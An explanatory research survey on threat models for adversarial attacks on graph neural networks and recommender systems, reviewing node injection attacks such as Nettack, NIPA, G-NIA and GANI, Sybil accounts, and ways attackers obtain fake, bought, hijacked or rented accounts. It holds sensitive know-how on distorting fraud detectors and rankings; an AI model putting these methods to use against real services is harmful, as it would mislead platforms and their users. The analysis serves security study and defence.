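# Threat models for attacks on social networks and recommender systems that learn from graphs: who can add nodes, and what that limits

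## Graph-based systems and what an attacker could change

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of links that join pairs of nodes. Much of the data that online services hold about their users forms a graph. On a social network, the nodes are accounts and the links are friendships or follows. In a web shop, the nodes are customers and products, and each purchase links a customer to a product. Companies train models on such graphs to suggest friends, to rank posts, products and advertisements, and to find spammers and fraudsters.

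Rankings and fraud verdicts are worth money, so some people have a reason to distort them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on neural networks that learn from graphs whose nodes carry data. It found that changing a few links or data entries could make a model misclassify a chosen node. Much later research lets the attacker edit any link or add any node. But a real attacker works through accounts, and must create, buy or take over each one and then get it connected to others. How much this limits an attack depends on what the service treats as a node and a link, and on what its models compute from them.

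### Nodes, links and node data

Four kinds of graph come up again and again in this field.

| Graph | Nodes | What a link records | Who creates the link | Typical node data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow network | Accounts | One account follows another | The follower alone, unless the followed account is private | Profile text, number of followers |
| Friendship network | Accounts | Two users have agreed to be friends | One user asks and the other accepts | Age, gender, number of friends |
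| User-item graph | Users and items | A user clicked on, saved or bought an item | The user alone | A user's history; an item's text and image |
| Review graph | Reviewers, reviews and products | A reviewer wrote a review; the review concerns a product | The reviewer, if the site publishes the review | Review text, star rating, date |

The fourth column matters most to an attacker. An out-link is a link that an account makes, and an in-link is one that others make to it. A new account on a follow network can make out-links freely, but other accounts don't have to follow it back. In a friendship network, every link needs the other side's consent. In a user-item graph, no consent is needed, so a user can create a link to a product just by clicking on it.

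Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that a single party runs and that pose as separate people. An attack edge is a link between an attacker's account and a genuine user's account. The attacker can create as many links among the Sybil accounts as they like, but where links need acceptance, attack edges are scarce because genuine users must agree to them.

### What a model computes from the graph

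A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node by combining its own data with that of its neighbours. Every node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its data. In each round, or layer, the model condenses the vectors of a node's neighbours into one (by taking their mean, for example), merges the result with the node's own vector and applies learned weights. After two rounds, a node's vector also depends on the neighbours of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) highlights two properties of this method. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and all nodes share the same learned weights, so one trained model works on graphs of any size. Because the weights are shared, a service can compute a vector for an account that joined after training, including one created by an attacker, without changing the model.

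Pinterest's PinSage is a well-documented example. Pinterest users save images with captions, called pins, into collections called boards. *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Ying, He and colleagues, 2018) describes a graph of 2 billion pins, 1 billion boards and 18 billion links, each of which recorded that a pin belonged to a board. A pin's data consisted of 4,096 numbers computed from its image, 256 from its text, and the logarithm of its degree (its number of links). PinSage runs short random walks from a pin, takes a fixed number of the most visited nodes as the neighbourhood, and weights each by its share of the visits, rather than averaging over all neighbours.

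Ying and colleagues measured how often a model's top 500 candidates, chosen from a sample of 5 million pins, included the pin a user went on to engage with. The rate was 67% of test pairs for PinSage, 46% for a version with a plain mean trained on equally hard examples, and 27% for the best model that used image and text but no graph. Much of PinSage's performance therefore comes from the links, which is why an attacker would want to change them.

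*Pixie* (Eksombatchai, Jindal and colleagues, 2017) describes a Pinterest recommender that uses random walks and doesn't need a neural network. Each walk starts at a pin the user recently viewed. The system picks one of that pin's boards at random, then a random pin on that board, adds one to the new pin's visit count, and continues from there. After a number of steps, it returns to the starting pin and repeats the process. It recommends the pins with the highest counts. According to *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017), this amounts to computing Personalized PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to its starting point visits each node.

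When a user has several recent pins, Pixie runs separate walks from each. It scores each pin the walks reach by adding the square roots of its visit counts from each starting point and squaring the total. A pin with 100 visits from a single starting point scores 100, while one with 25 visits from each of four starting points scores 400.

A newcomer has less influence when it attaches to a popular node. Suppose someone creates a board that holds only two pins, the starting pin and one to promote. If the starting pin is already on d boards, an unbiased first step leads to the new board with probability 1/(d + 1), and then to the promoted pin half of the time. The chance of reaching the promoted pin this way is 1 in 8 for d = 3 and about 1 in 2,000 for d = 1,000.

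The output of such a model seldom determines by itself what users see. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system at the Russian social network VK, where an earlier stage picks candidates, a GNN scores them, and a separate ranking model uses that score as one of its inputs. An attacker who shifts the GNN's output therefore changes one input to the final ranking, and experiments on a GNN alone probably overstate the effect on the recommendations users get.

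### How companies turn actions into links

VK's graph contains only active users, 194 million of them, joined by 28 billion links that each record a mutual friendship. Anyone who joined after the last snapshot, or was inactive when the company took it, has no links in the graph until the next periodic retraining. For these users the model falls back on gender, age and degree, which are weak predictors. Utushkin and colleagues measured how often their model ranked a candidate whom the user then befriended above one whom the user did not, where chance would give 0.5. The model scored 0.524 with those three facts alone, 0.600 with only a learned vector for each user, and 0.628 with both. An attacker who only edits an account's profile fields therefore has little to gain from this particular model.

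Snapchat began with a similar rule and then tightened it. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first graph of friendships between recently active users, from which the company computed new vectors every day. Because social circles change, Snapchat later kept only the links between users who had recently interacted. The sparser graph gave better recommendations at a lower cost. Under this rule, a fake account that gains a friend and then stops interacting with them loses that link. Snapchat also uses the friend-recommendation vectors to detect bad actors, so the same links affect both systems.

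Other services build their graphs from more kinds of action. *TwHIN* (El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a Twitter system that learned from follows, favourites, replies, retweets and clicks, with more than a billion nodes and a hundred billion links. It learned a separate vector for every node rather than using a GNN. When an update added a node, the system gave it either a random vector or the average of its neighbours' vectors, adjusted for the type of link. With the second method, an account's choice of whom to follow could determine its starting vector. At Pinterest, *MultiBiSage* (2022) extended the older pin-board graph with interactions such as adding a product to a cart, following someone, and clicking through to a page and staying there for a long time.

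Meta's *RankGraph-2* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) can link two users without either one sending or accepting a request. It connects a user to an item after a click, like, share or purchase, and weights each type of action by its business value. It then connects two users who have both engaged with at least a set minimum number of the same items. In principle, an account could become a stranger's neighbour in the graph by acting on enough of the same items.

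Three further rules make it harder for a new account to influence the model. Meta keeps user-user links for only about 100 million nodes, selected by business value. It keeps only the heaviest links of each node. The model also draws each node's neighbours from the 50 users and 50 items that random walks rank as most important. Wu and colleagues do not define business value, but a cheap new account seems unlikely to meet that criterion.

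How long links take to appear and how long they last vary just as much. Meta rebuilds its graph every three hours from the last 24 hours of activity, and fresh vectors follow about two hours after the activity. A link expires within a day or so unless the account repeats the behaviour. Pinterest compiled Pixie's graph once a day, and its current system, described in *OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), also collects links and builds a graph daily. A pin saved to a board can stay there indefinitely. LinkedIn updates the vectors of members and items in near real time when a member clicks, connects or applies for a job, according to *LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024). VK does not say how often it retrains, but one full training run takes 63 hours, so a new account presumably waits days to be included.

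Companies take opposite approaches to accounts with little activity or few links. VK and Snapchat leave inactive users out. Pinterest's OmniSage removes some links from nodes that have many, keeping about d^0.86 of a node's d links (about 2,750 out of 10,000), but exempts nodes with few links. If a node has no links, OmniSage uses zeros in place of its neighbours' data. LinkedIn adds artificial links. For nodes in the bottom 30% by number of out-links, it finds about 50 similar nodes in the top 10% and links them. For members, it judges similarity by a language model's encoding of their profiles.

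A LinkedIn account with little activity can thus gain prominent neighbours in the graph through its profile text alone. Borisyuk and colleagues added these links so that information would flow from active nodes to inactive ones, which shapes how the model represents the new account. The links do not necessarily let the new account change how the model represents its prominent neighbours.

Companies say they adopted most of these rules to improve relevance and reduce computation, but some of the rules also hinder attackers. Pixie's designers deleted boards with a wide mix of topics and cut popular pins' links to the boards whose topics they fitted worst, which shrank the graph from over 100 billion links to 17 billion. In their tests, the best setting improved predictions of what users would save by 58%. This kind of pruning would also tend to remove a board that an attacker made to pair a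 popular pin with something unrelated.

In PinSage and OmniSage, the nodes are pins and boards, not users. Adding a node to these graphs means posting a pin or creating a board, which one account can do many times.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. If two papers use different threat models, the attacks they describe may pose very different dangers even if the reported success rates are the same.

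An attacker's goal may be narrow, such as getting one fraudulent account classified as honest or one product recommended more often, or it may be to reduce a system's overall accuracy. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target, the node whose classification the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the attacker controls the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker manipulates other nodes instead of the target. They give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how another account is classified.

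An attacker's knowledge covers both the model and the data. A white-box attacker knows all of the model's internals, including its learned weights. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance of the training data and the type of model but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals and at most observes outputs. Papers draw these lines in different places, and some attacks called black-box still assume a complete copy of the graph, which no ordinary user of a social network has. An attacker who cannot inspect the real model may train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and plan the attack on that, hoping it will also work on the real one. Zügner and colleagues found that their attacks also worked on other types of model. By default they gave the attacker the full data, to study the worst case, but they also reported success with only part of it.

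Most disagreement about whether these attacks are realistic concerns what the attacker can change. A graph modification attack changes the links or data of existing nodes. A node injection attack adds new nodes, with data and links the attacker chooses, and leaves existing nodes unchanged. In practice, injection most closely resembles registering new accounts. Hijacking or buying established accounts is closer to modification, because those accounts already have a history and links.

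Zügner and colleagues let an attacker change the link between two nodes if the attacker controls either of them. This is realistic for removing a friendship, because one side can end it alone. But it overstates the attacker's power to add friendships, since not everybody accepts every request. On a follow network, the rule fits the attacker's out-links but not the in-links.

Attacks also differ in timing. Evasion changes the input to a trained model, while poisoning changes the data it trains on. Poisoning is harder to plan because the attacker must anticipate the weights that training will produce on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues point out that the nodes a model classifies often belong to the graph it trains on, so an altered node affects both stages. In production, the effect of a change depends on when the model trains and on which data. PinSage trained on a fifth of the boards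 and then computed vectors for every pin, so most new material reached the model only as input. VK retrains from scratch at intervals, so a fake account that survives until the next run becomes training data.

The last part of the threat model is the attacker's resources. Papers usually express these as a budget, which is the maximum number of nodes, links or data changes that an attack may use. Zügner and colleagues cap the total number of changed links and data entries, and they also require the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of degrees so that the change does not stand out. This kind of budget counts every change equally. Editing a word in a profile and persuading a stranger to accept a friend request each use up one unit, although the second takes far more effort. Converting the count into money and time requires evidence about what accounts cost and how long they last.

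### A worked example

A toy detector shows how these limits interact. It gives each account a score, the mean of d values: the account's own and those of its d − 1 neighbours. A value of +1 stands for honest and a negative value for fraudulent, and the sign of the mean decides the verdict. The target and all its neighbours have the value +1, so its score is +1. An attacker who wants the target flagged as a fraud now adds k accounts, each with the value −x and each linked to the target. The new score is

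(d − kx) / (d + k),

which is negative exactly when kx > d.

If the system accepts no value below −1, then x is at most 1 and the attacker must add more accounts than there are honest values. This takes 4 new accounts for a target with d = 3 (3 would produce a tie at zero) and 101 for a target with d = 100. If the system puts no limit on x, one account is enough for any target. For example, with d = 100 and x = 101, the score is −1/101.

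When an experiment lets injected nodes carry arbitrary feature values, a single node can defeat the model, and the result may have little to do with graphs. Real systems often rule out such values through the way they encode data. VK sorts ages into brackets before the model uses them, so an absurdly high age falls in the same bracket as a merely high one. PinSage computes image features from the picture, so an attacker who wants unusual values has to find a picture that produces them.

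The example also assumes the attacker can create all k links. On a friendship network, the target would have to accept 101 requests from strangers. On Meta's graph, each new account would need to have enough items in common with the target, and its link to the target would need enough weight to avoid being cut.

Some models do not weigh neighbours equally. In the graph convolutional network that Zügner and colleagues attacked, a standard early type of GNN, the weight of a neighbour u in the sum for a node v is 1/√(D_v D_u), where D is a node's number of links plus one. A neighbour with few links therefore counts for more. Suppose that the target with d = 100 has 99 genuine neighbours with 99 links each, and that each fake account is linked only to the target. Leaving out the factor 1/√D_v, which all terms share, a genuine neighbour contributes 1/√100 = 0.1 and a fake one 1/√2, or about 0.71.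 With x still capped at 1, the sign flips at 15 fake accounts instead of 101.

Attacking this one target therefore takes 101, 15 or 1 accounts, depending on how the model weighs links and what range of data it accepts. Each figure assumes that the accounts already exist and are linked to the target.

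## Attacks that add nodes, and what they assume

### From editing links to adding nodes

Nettack, a 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, chooses its changes using a surrogate model. The surrogate is a two-layer graph convolutional network without the nonlinear step between the layers, which makes the exact effect of any single change quick to compute. In each round, Nettack scores every permitted change to a link or a data entry and makes the one that pushes the target furthest towards a wrong class. It stops when it has used up its budget.

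The main tests, like most of those in later papers, used citation networks. The nodes are papers, the links are citations, each node's data lists the words in the paper, and the model sorts papers by topic. On Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers, Nettack could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. The share of targets that a retrained model classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. When Nettack could alter only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the share fell to 67%. Linking the target to random papers on other topics reduced it to 61%, so random changes to the target's own links did more damage than planned changes to its neighbours.

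Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) aims to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. It works out how a small change to each link or data entry would alter the model's error after full training, flips the one with the largest effect, and repeats. Wang, Luo and colleagues calculated in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) that the computation needed for each step grows with the square of the number of nodes. In their tests, Metattack took up to 3,000 times as long as their method and could not handle graphs of more than about 13,000 nodes.

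Both attacks rewire nodes that belong to other people. In *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that doing this on Facebook would require the attacker to break into members' accounts or the database, or talk members into adding and dropping friends. They argued that creating fake profiles takes fewer resources and is less likely to get the attacker caught. Wang and colleagues made the same case for Twitter and Weibo, where a new account can follow people or comment on the same posts as they do. In *TDGIA*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) gave the example of publishing fake papers to distort a citation network.

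The argument is sound for the accounts but weaker for their links. In the Facebook example, the attacker must still "manipulate real members to link to the fake member profiles", the same kind of persuasion that Sun and colleagues count among the difficulties of editing links. The argument is stronger for follows and citations, which need no consent, though whether a follow affects the followed account depends on how the model treats link direction.

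### The enlarged graph

Nearly all injection attacks share one mathematical form. Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph with n nodes: a table of n rows and n columns with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Let X hold one row of data per node. After an attacker injects m nodes, the two matrices become

A′ = [ A  B ; Bᵀ  C ]  and  X′ = [ X ; Z ],

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks. B records the links between old and new nodes, Bᵀ is the same block with rows and columns swapped, C records the links among the new nodes, and Z holds the new nodes' data. A modification attack changes A and X, while an injection attack chooses B, C and Z. If the nodes are accounts, B contains the attack edges and C the links among the Sybil accounts.

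Zou and colleagues state the attacker's problem as follows. Let T be the set of target nodes, yᵢ the true class of node i, and M the model. The attacker wants to

minimise the number of nodes i in T with M(A′, X′)ᵢ = yᵢ,

subject to m ≤ b, at most d links for each new node, and ‖Z‖ ≤ Δ.

The three limits apply to the number of new nodes, the number of links per node, and the size of the data values. Like Nettack's budget, they count every link equally, however hard it is to obtain. In a poisoning attack, M is the model trained on the altered graph, so evaluating a candidate attack exactly requires retraining the model.

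Almost any model that uses links is vulnerable in principle to an attacker who adds nodes. Zou and colleagues prove this for every model whose prediction for a node can depend on the links and does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. The proof starts with two graphs that have the same nodes and data but different links, and in which the model makes different predictions for node i. Merging them at i, so that i keeps its neighbours from both, produces a graph that contains each original in full. The model makes only one prediction for i in the merged graph, so it must differ from at least one of the earlier two. An attacker starting from that original could therefore have changed the prediction for i just by adding nodes. The proof puts no useful limit on how many nodes this takes, so it is little help in judging how difficult an attack would be.

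### Trial and error: NIPA

Sun and colleagues built the first of these attacks, NIPA (Node Injection Poisoning Attack), on Q-learning. In this form of reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action. At each step, NIPA picks one of the fake nodes, then any other node to link it to, then a class label for the fake node. It then checks a simulated classifier trained on the altered graph. The reward is +1 if the classifier's error rate has risen and −1 otherwise.

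Splitting the step into three successive choices makes the search manageable. In Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 papers and six topics, an attacker who adds 1% more nodes adds 21. Making all three choices together would mean comparing 21 × 2,131 × 6 = 268,506 options, whereas making them one at a time means comparing 21 + 2,131 + 6 = 2,158.

Accuracy on Citeseer fell from 77.3% to 70.1% with 1% fake nodes and to 62.0% with 10%. On Pubmed, a network of 19,717 papers, 10% fake nodes cut accuracy from 85.6% to 69.0%. The same number of fake nodes with random links and labels cut it to 77.0%, so the number of nodes alone accounts for about half of the damage. Adding this many fake accounts would be conspicuous on a large service, since 1% of VK's graph of 194 million users would be 1.9 million accounts.

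Two features of NIPA's design make these results hard to apply to a real service. First, the attacker chooses the fake nodes' labels in the training data, although a company normally labels accounts by its own criteria. Second, NIPA creates the fake nodes' data by averaging the real nodes' data and adding random noise, which gives fractional values where real papers have only zeros and ones. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) rebuilt NIPA and adapted it to attack an already trained model with one fake node. When they forced the data into zeros and ones, the attack had almost no effect on Citeseer. They could reproduce the original results only with the fractional values, which they believe explain NIPA's success.

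### Following the gradient: AFGSM and TDGIA

Wang and colleagues developed AFGSM (Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method) as a faster method that also designs the new node's data. A gradient measures how quickly an outcome changes as each input changes. AFGSM uses the same simplified surrogate as Nettack and assumes that one new node barely alters the degrees of existing nodes. The target's score then depends linearly on the new node's data and links, so a formula gives an approximately optimal choice without a search.

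The surrogate has learned how strongly each word points to each topic, and AFGSM's formula favours words that point more strongly to the wrong topic than to the right one. AFGSM then picks the links that lower the target's score most, adds the node, and moves on to the next. Each fake paper must contain an average number of words, and every pair of its words must occur together in at least one real paper.

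For each target, AFGSM could add ten nodes and 20 links. On Citeseer, this cut a graph convolutional network's accuracy on 50 chosen targets from 89.2% to 22.4%. Accuracy fell to 10.4% when the attacker retrained the surrogate after every addition, matching an adapted version of Metattack. Ten fake nodes with random links and data lowered it only to 77.2%. The budget was generous because papers in Citeseer have 3.5 links on average, so the fakes could easily outnumber a target's genuine neighbours.

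Wang and colleagues also tested attackers with less freedom. In one version, the new nodes had to use data sampled at random from the original graph. In another, they could not link directly to the target, a restriction meant to represent Facebook users whose privacy settings block friend requests from strangers with no friends in common. Both versions still caused errors but were much weaker than the full attack. The nodes' data mattered more than in Nettack, presumably because Nettack can only change an existing node's data, while an injection attacker writes a new node's data from scratch.

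On a much larger graph of 149,177 Reddit posts, AFGSM could choose only the links. A target with d links received d/2 fake neighbours with d links between them, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.2%. Posts in this graph have at least 35 links on average, so a typical target required 17 or more fake nodes.

TDGIA (Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack) grew out of the KDD Cup 2020, a public contest in which contestants could add at most 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000. They could see the graph and the labels of the training nodes, but not the defenders' models, which had finished training before the attack. TDGIA first links the fake nodes to existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable. It then adjusts the fake nodes' data to mislead a surrogate model. With fake nodes equal to 1% of the targets, it lowered the defending models' accuracy by 8.08%,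 compared with 3.7% for the best of several hundred contest entries. These losses are far smaller than AFGSM's, but the task was harder because there were about 100 targets for each fake node and many of the models had defences.

### One node and one link: G-NIA and G2A2C

To test how little an attacker needs, Tao and colleagues allowed only one new node with one link, added after the model had finished training. They optimised the node's data and link separately for each target to find the best possible result. This made the model misclassify 100% of nodes in a sample of Reddit posts, 98.60% in a sample of Amazon products, and 94.98% in Citeseer.

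Optimising each attack separately is slow, so they trained a generator called G-NIA (Generalizable Node Injection Attack) to produce attacks directly. It consists of two small neural networks:

1. The first network takes the surrogate's representation of the target, together with the weights for its true class and for the likeliest wrong class, and produces the new node's data.
2. The second takes those data and scores the target and its neighbours as places to attach the new node. G-NIA links the node to the one with the highest score.

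Tao and colleagues trained the generator on some nodes and tested it on others. It ran about 500 times faster than the separate optimisation and caused errors on 99.90% of the Reddit posts and 98.76% of the products. In a harder test, one new node with several links had to change the classifications of three nearby targets at once. The error rates were 92.62% for posts, 95.42% for products and 63.51% for Citeseer. MonTi, a later injection attack on fraud detectors, also attacks several targets together.

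The type of data helps to explain these figures. Posts and products are described by continuous numbers, and the attacker may use any value between the lowest and highest in the real data. A fake post can therefore take extreme values in hundreds of columns at once, even if no real post resembles it. Citeseer describes papers by lists of words, which gives the attacker less freedom. When Tao and colleagues limited the new paper to the average number of words instead of the maximum, the success rate of the separate optimisation fell from 94.98% to 86.97%. When they used G-NIA against a graph attention network, a type of model it had not trained on, the error rate on Citeseer was 36.49%, compared with 21.09% without any attack, but on the Reddit posts it was still 94.60%.

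Tao and colleagues also cut the Reddit graph down to about 10,000 posts, which left an average of 3.7 links per post, roughly a tenth or less of the average in Wang and colleagues' larger sample. An added node has more influence on a node with few links, so this sampling probably made the targets easier to sway.

G-NIA needs a surrogate that resembles the real model. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement with G2A2C, which learns from the real model's outputs. It uses an actor-critic method, a type of reinforcement learning in which one component chooses actions and another predicts their reward. G2A2C creates a node with data suited to the target's surroundings, attaches it, and queries the model. The reward is the resulting rise in the model's error on the target, plus a bonus if the target's classification changes. G2A2C keeps adding links or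 nodes until the classification changes or the budget runs out.

Ju and colleagues tested G2A2C on eight datasets. With one injected node and one link, it raised the error rate of a graph convolutional network from 8.5% to 98.7% on Reddit posts, but only from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora, a citation network. With three injected nodes per target, accuracy fell to around 10% on all eight datasets. Extra nodes helped the attacker most, followed by a looser limit on unusual data, then extra links per node. If this pattern carried over to a social network, the number of accounts an attacker could add would limit the attack more than the number of links each account makes.

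The assumption that an attacker can make these queries is hard to meet. The reward depends on the model's confidence as well as its final classification, and few services would show a user how confident a spam filter is about somebody else's account. On a live network, an attacker would also have to actually create every trial link and then wait for the service to update its graph, which takes hours at Meta and probably days at VK.

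### Why injected nodes stand out

By 2021, injection attacks appeared more realistic and more damaging than link editing. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) explained why these attacks do so much damage and identified a weakness in them.

They first prove that, in a simplified linear model with no defence, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack with the same or a larger budget. The proof works mainly by converting modifications into injections. If a modification attacker would add a link between nodes u and v, an injection attacker can instead add a new node w, link it to both, and choose its data so that the prediction for u changes by the same amount. The injection attacker can then adjust w's data further to do more damage.

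The comparison between injecting nodes and editing links depends on how the attack budget counts each change. An injected node, together with its links, counts as one unit, the same as one edited link. But in a friendship network, an injected node w would need the consent of both users u and v to link to them, so the injection attacker might need more effort for the same effect.

The weakness concerns homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Chen and colleagues measure a node's homophily as the cosine similarity between its own data and a weighted sum of its neighbours' data. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. They prove that w grows steadily less similar to its target as the attacker optimises w's data. A defender can therefore cut every link between nodes whose similarity is below a threshold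 such as zero. In their experiments, GNNGuard, an existing defence of this type, reduced the damage from injection to little or nothing, but modification attacks still changed some predictions.

Their remedy, the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), makes the attacker care about similarity as well. Instead of minimising only the attack loss L, which is lower when the model makes more mistakes, the attacker minimises

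L − λH,

where H is the average homophily of the injected nodes and λ sets how much it counts. In tests with 38 defence models and six datasets, attacks with this term got past the pruning defences and did more damage than earlier injection attacks.

A small example shows how the remedy increases the number of fake nodes an attacker needs. Let each node have two numbers between −1 and 1, and let a detector add up (first number − second number) over a target and its neighbours. The detector labels the target honest if the total is positive. The target and its three neighbours all have the data (1, 0), so the total is 4. A fake neighbour with the data (−1, 1) lowers the total by 2, so three of them make it negative. But their cosine similarity to the target is about −0.71, so a defender who cuts links with similarity below zero removes them all. A fake neighbour with the data (0.1, 1) has a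 similarity of about 0.1 and keeps its link, but it lowers the total by only 0.9. The attacker now needs five fake neighbours instead of three.

Pruning suits graphs in which genuine neighbours are alike. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *GANI* that in four citation networks, on average 87% to 91% of a paper's neighbours shared its topic. Where genuine links often join dissimilar nodes, pruning would cut many of them, and a defender would have to accept that loss or set a looser threshold.

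### Fake nodes that look ordinary: GANI

Fang and colleagues argue that fake nodes can stand out even when they resemble their neighbours. Earlier attacks often gave every new node the same number of links, or a kind of data that no real node has. Their attack, GANI, copies the statistics of the real graph. It gives each fake node as many links as a randomly chosen real node, capped at twice the average, then assigns it a random class and fills in the data entries most common in that class.

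That leaves the attacker only the choice of neighbours, which GANI makes with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of candidate link sets, swaps links between them, replaces some links at random, and keeps the sets that cause the most errors in a surrogate model. If two sets tie, it chooses the one that leaves the existing nodes with a smaller share of neighbours from their own class.

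These limits considerably reduce the damage. When GANI added 5% fake nodes to Cora, the accuracy of a retrained graph convolutional network fell from 83.6% to 77.3%, which, given the size of the test set, is about one extra error per fake paper. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.3%. Fang and colleagues adapted Nettack, Metattack, AFGSM, G-NIA and TDGIA to the same task, and none brought accuracy on Cora below 81%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since some of these attacks were designed to hit single targets and several had to use data copied from real nodes. But the requirement to copy data is informative, because much of the strength of earlier attacks came from their freedom to invent it.

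A defence that removes links between papers with few words in common hardly helped against GANI, raising accuracy on Cora from 77.3% to 78.4%. GANI's fake papers use the most common words of a topic, so they probably share enough words with many real papers to keep their links.

### What the methods take for granted

The tests of NIPA, AFGSM, G-NIA, G2A2C and GANI use graphs whose nodes are papers, products, posts and encyclopedia articles, not user accounts. Tao and colleagues motivate G-NIA with the example of a single malicious follower, but they tested it on graphs without followers. Their product graph links two items when customers buy them together, so a seller who lists a new item can attach it to a bestseller only by getting customers to buy both.

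In all of these methods, a link exists as soon as the attacker chooses it. This can understate how many accounts an attacker needs. For example, if a target accepts one in five friend requests from strangers, and decides on each request independently, an attacker who wants three fake neighbours would need 15 accounts on average.

The methods also assume that no one removes the fake nodes before they take effect. The nodes take effect the next time the model makes a prediction about the target in an evasion attack, or the next time it is trained in a poisoning attack.

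| Method | Choice of neighbours | Links without consent | Data of the new nodes | Sight of the graph | Fake nodes must survive until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPA | Any node | Yes, though its designers mention persuading real members | Average of real data plus noise; attacker also sets the training labels | Whole graph | Next training run |
| AFGSM | Any node; one variant excludes the target | Yes | Chosen words, average number, no new word pairs | Whole graph | Next training run |
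| TDGIA | Any node, up to a cap on links | Yes | Any values up to a size limit | Whole graph and training labels | Next verdict |
| G-NIA | The target or its neighbours | Yes | Any values in the real range, or a capped number of words | Whole graph | Next verdict |
| G2A2C | Nodes near the target | Yes | Chosen, with a penalty for unusual data | Whole graph and the model's answers | Next verdict, after many trial changes |
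| HAO | Any node, up to a cap on links | Yes | Any values in the real range, with a reward for resembling neighbours | Whole graph | Next verdict |
| GANI | Nodes outside the fake node's assigned class | Yes | Commonest entries of a random class | Whole graph | Next training run |

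## Who can create accounts, at what cost, and how long they last

Every injection attack described so far needs new nodes. When those nodes are accounts, the attacker has to pose as many different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave Sybil accounts their name, explains why this is so hard to prevent.

### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur studied peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without going through a company. He distinguished an entity, such as a computer that one party controls, from an identity, the name it presents to the others. An honest entity presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. A computer that knows the others only through their messages can try to tell them apart by consulting a trusted authority, testing them itself, or relying on identities it has already accepted.

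A test can show that two identities belong to different participants only if it requires something that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, a computer checking identities might send each one a puzzle that takes a lot of processing power, and reject any that miss the deadline. An attacker with ρ times the processing power of the weakest honest participant can then hold ρ identities, rounded down. If that participant uses a laptop, a machine 50 times as powerful can pose as 50 participants, and making the puzzle harder would exclude the laptop first. The computer must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and create an unlimited number of identities.

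An attacker can create more identities when the system relies on other participants to vouch for newcomers. If the system admits anyone that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who holds q identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the weakest computer can get multiple identities if honest participants run their tests at different times, because the attacker can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, that makes 100 identities.

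These attacks fail only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone runs the tests at the same time, and more vouchers are required than there are dishonest entities. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system, which leaves a trusted authority as the remaining defense. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must ensure each entity gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so.

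A social network has a central authority, the company that runs it, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But most companies ask for a phone number at sign-up rather than a passport, so they rely on mobile carriers to limit how many identities a person can get. Douceur described a similar arrangement in a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses. He warned that when a system relies on a mechanism built for something else, changes made to that mechanism for unrelated reasons can undermine the system's security. Cheap virtual phone numbers, which carriers and cloud companies sell for ordinary business purposes, are one such change.

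### Ways to get hold of a node

| How the attacker gets the node | What comes with it | Main obstacle | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers a new account | No history and no links | Sign-up checks and early removal | Anyone for a few accounts; commercial services and states for thousands |
| Buys an aged account | An older sign-up date, sometimes a history | Price, and the risk that the platform removes it | Merchants, commercial services, states |
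| Takes over someone's account | The owner's history and genuine links | Getting the login details before the owner notices | Criminals, commercial services, states |
| Rents a real person's account | The owner's history, links and verified identity | A separate deal with every person | Merchants, political campaigns, states |
| Adds their own item | A product, pin or video in the graph | Content rules and seller checks | Any user, merchant or creator |

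Old accounts don't always have many connections. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that the company disabled in 2026. A script had created them in bursts, and they then lay dormant. Most had little or no content and few or no connections. Meta believes the operator was stockpiling aged accounts for others to use, though it can't rule out that the operator meant to use them itself. In a graph that leaves out inactive users, like VK's or Snapchat's, such accounts would have no influence until someone started to use them.

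A hijacked account already has connections to real users (attack edges), which a new fake account would have to build. Meta found people trying to get its AI models to write fake login pages that would steal Facebook and Instagram passwords. A rented account also comes with these connections, and its owner can pass identity checks.

Merchants and creators can often add nodes without misrepresenting who they are. A shop adds an item node under its own name when it lists a product, and one account can add many items, as with pins on Pinterest.

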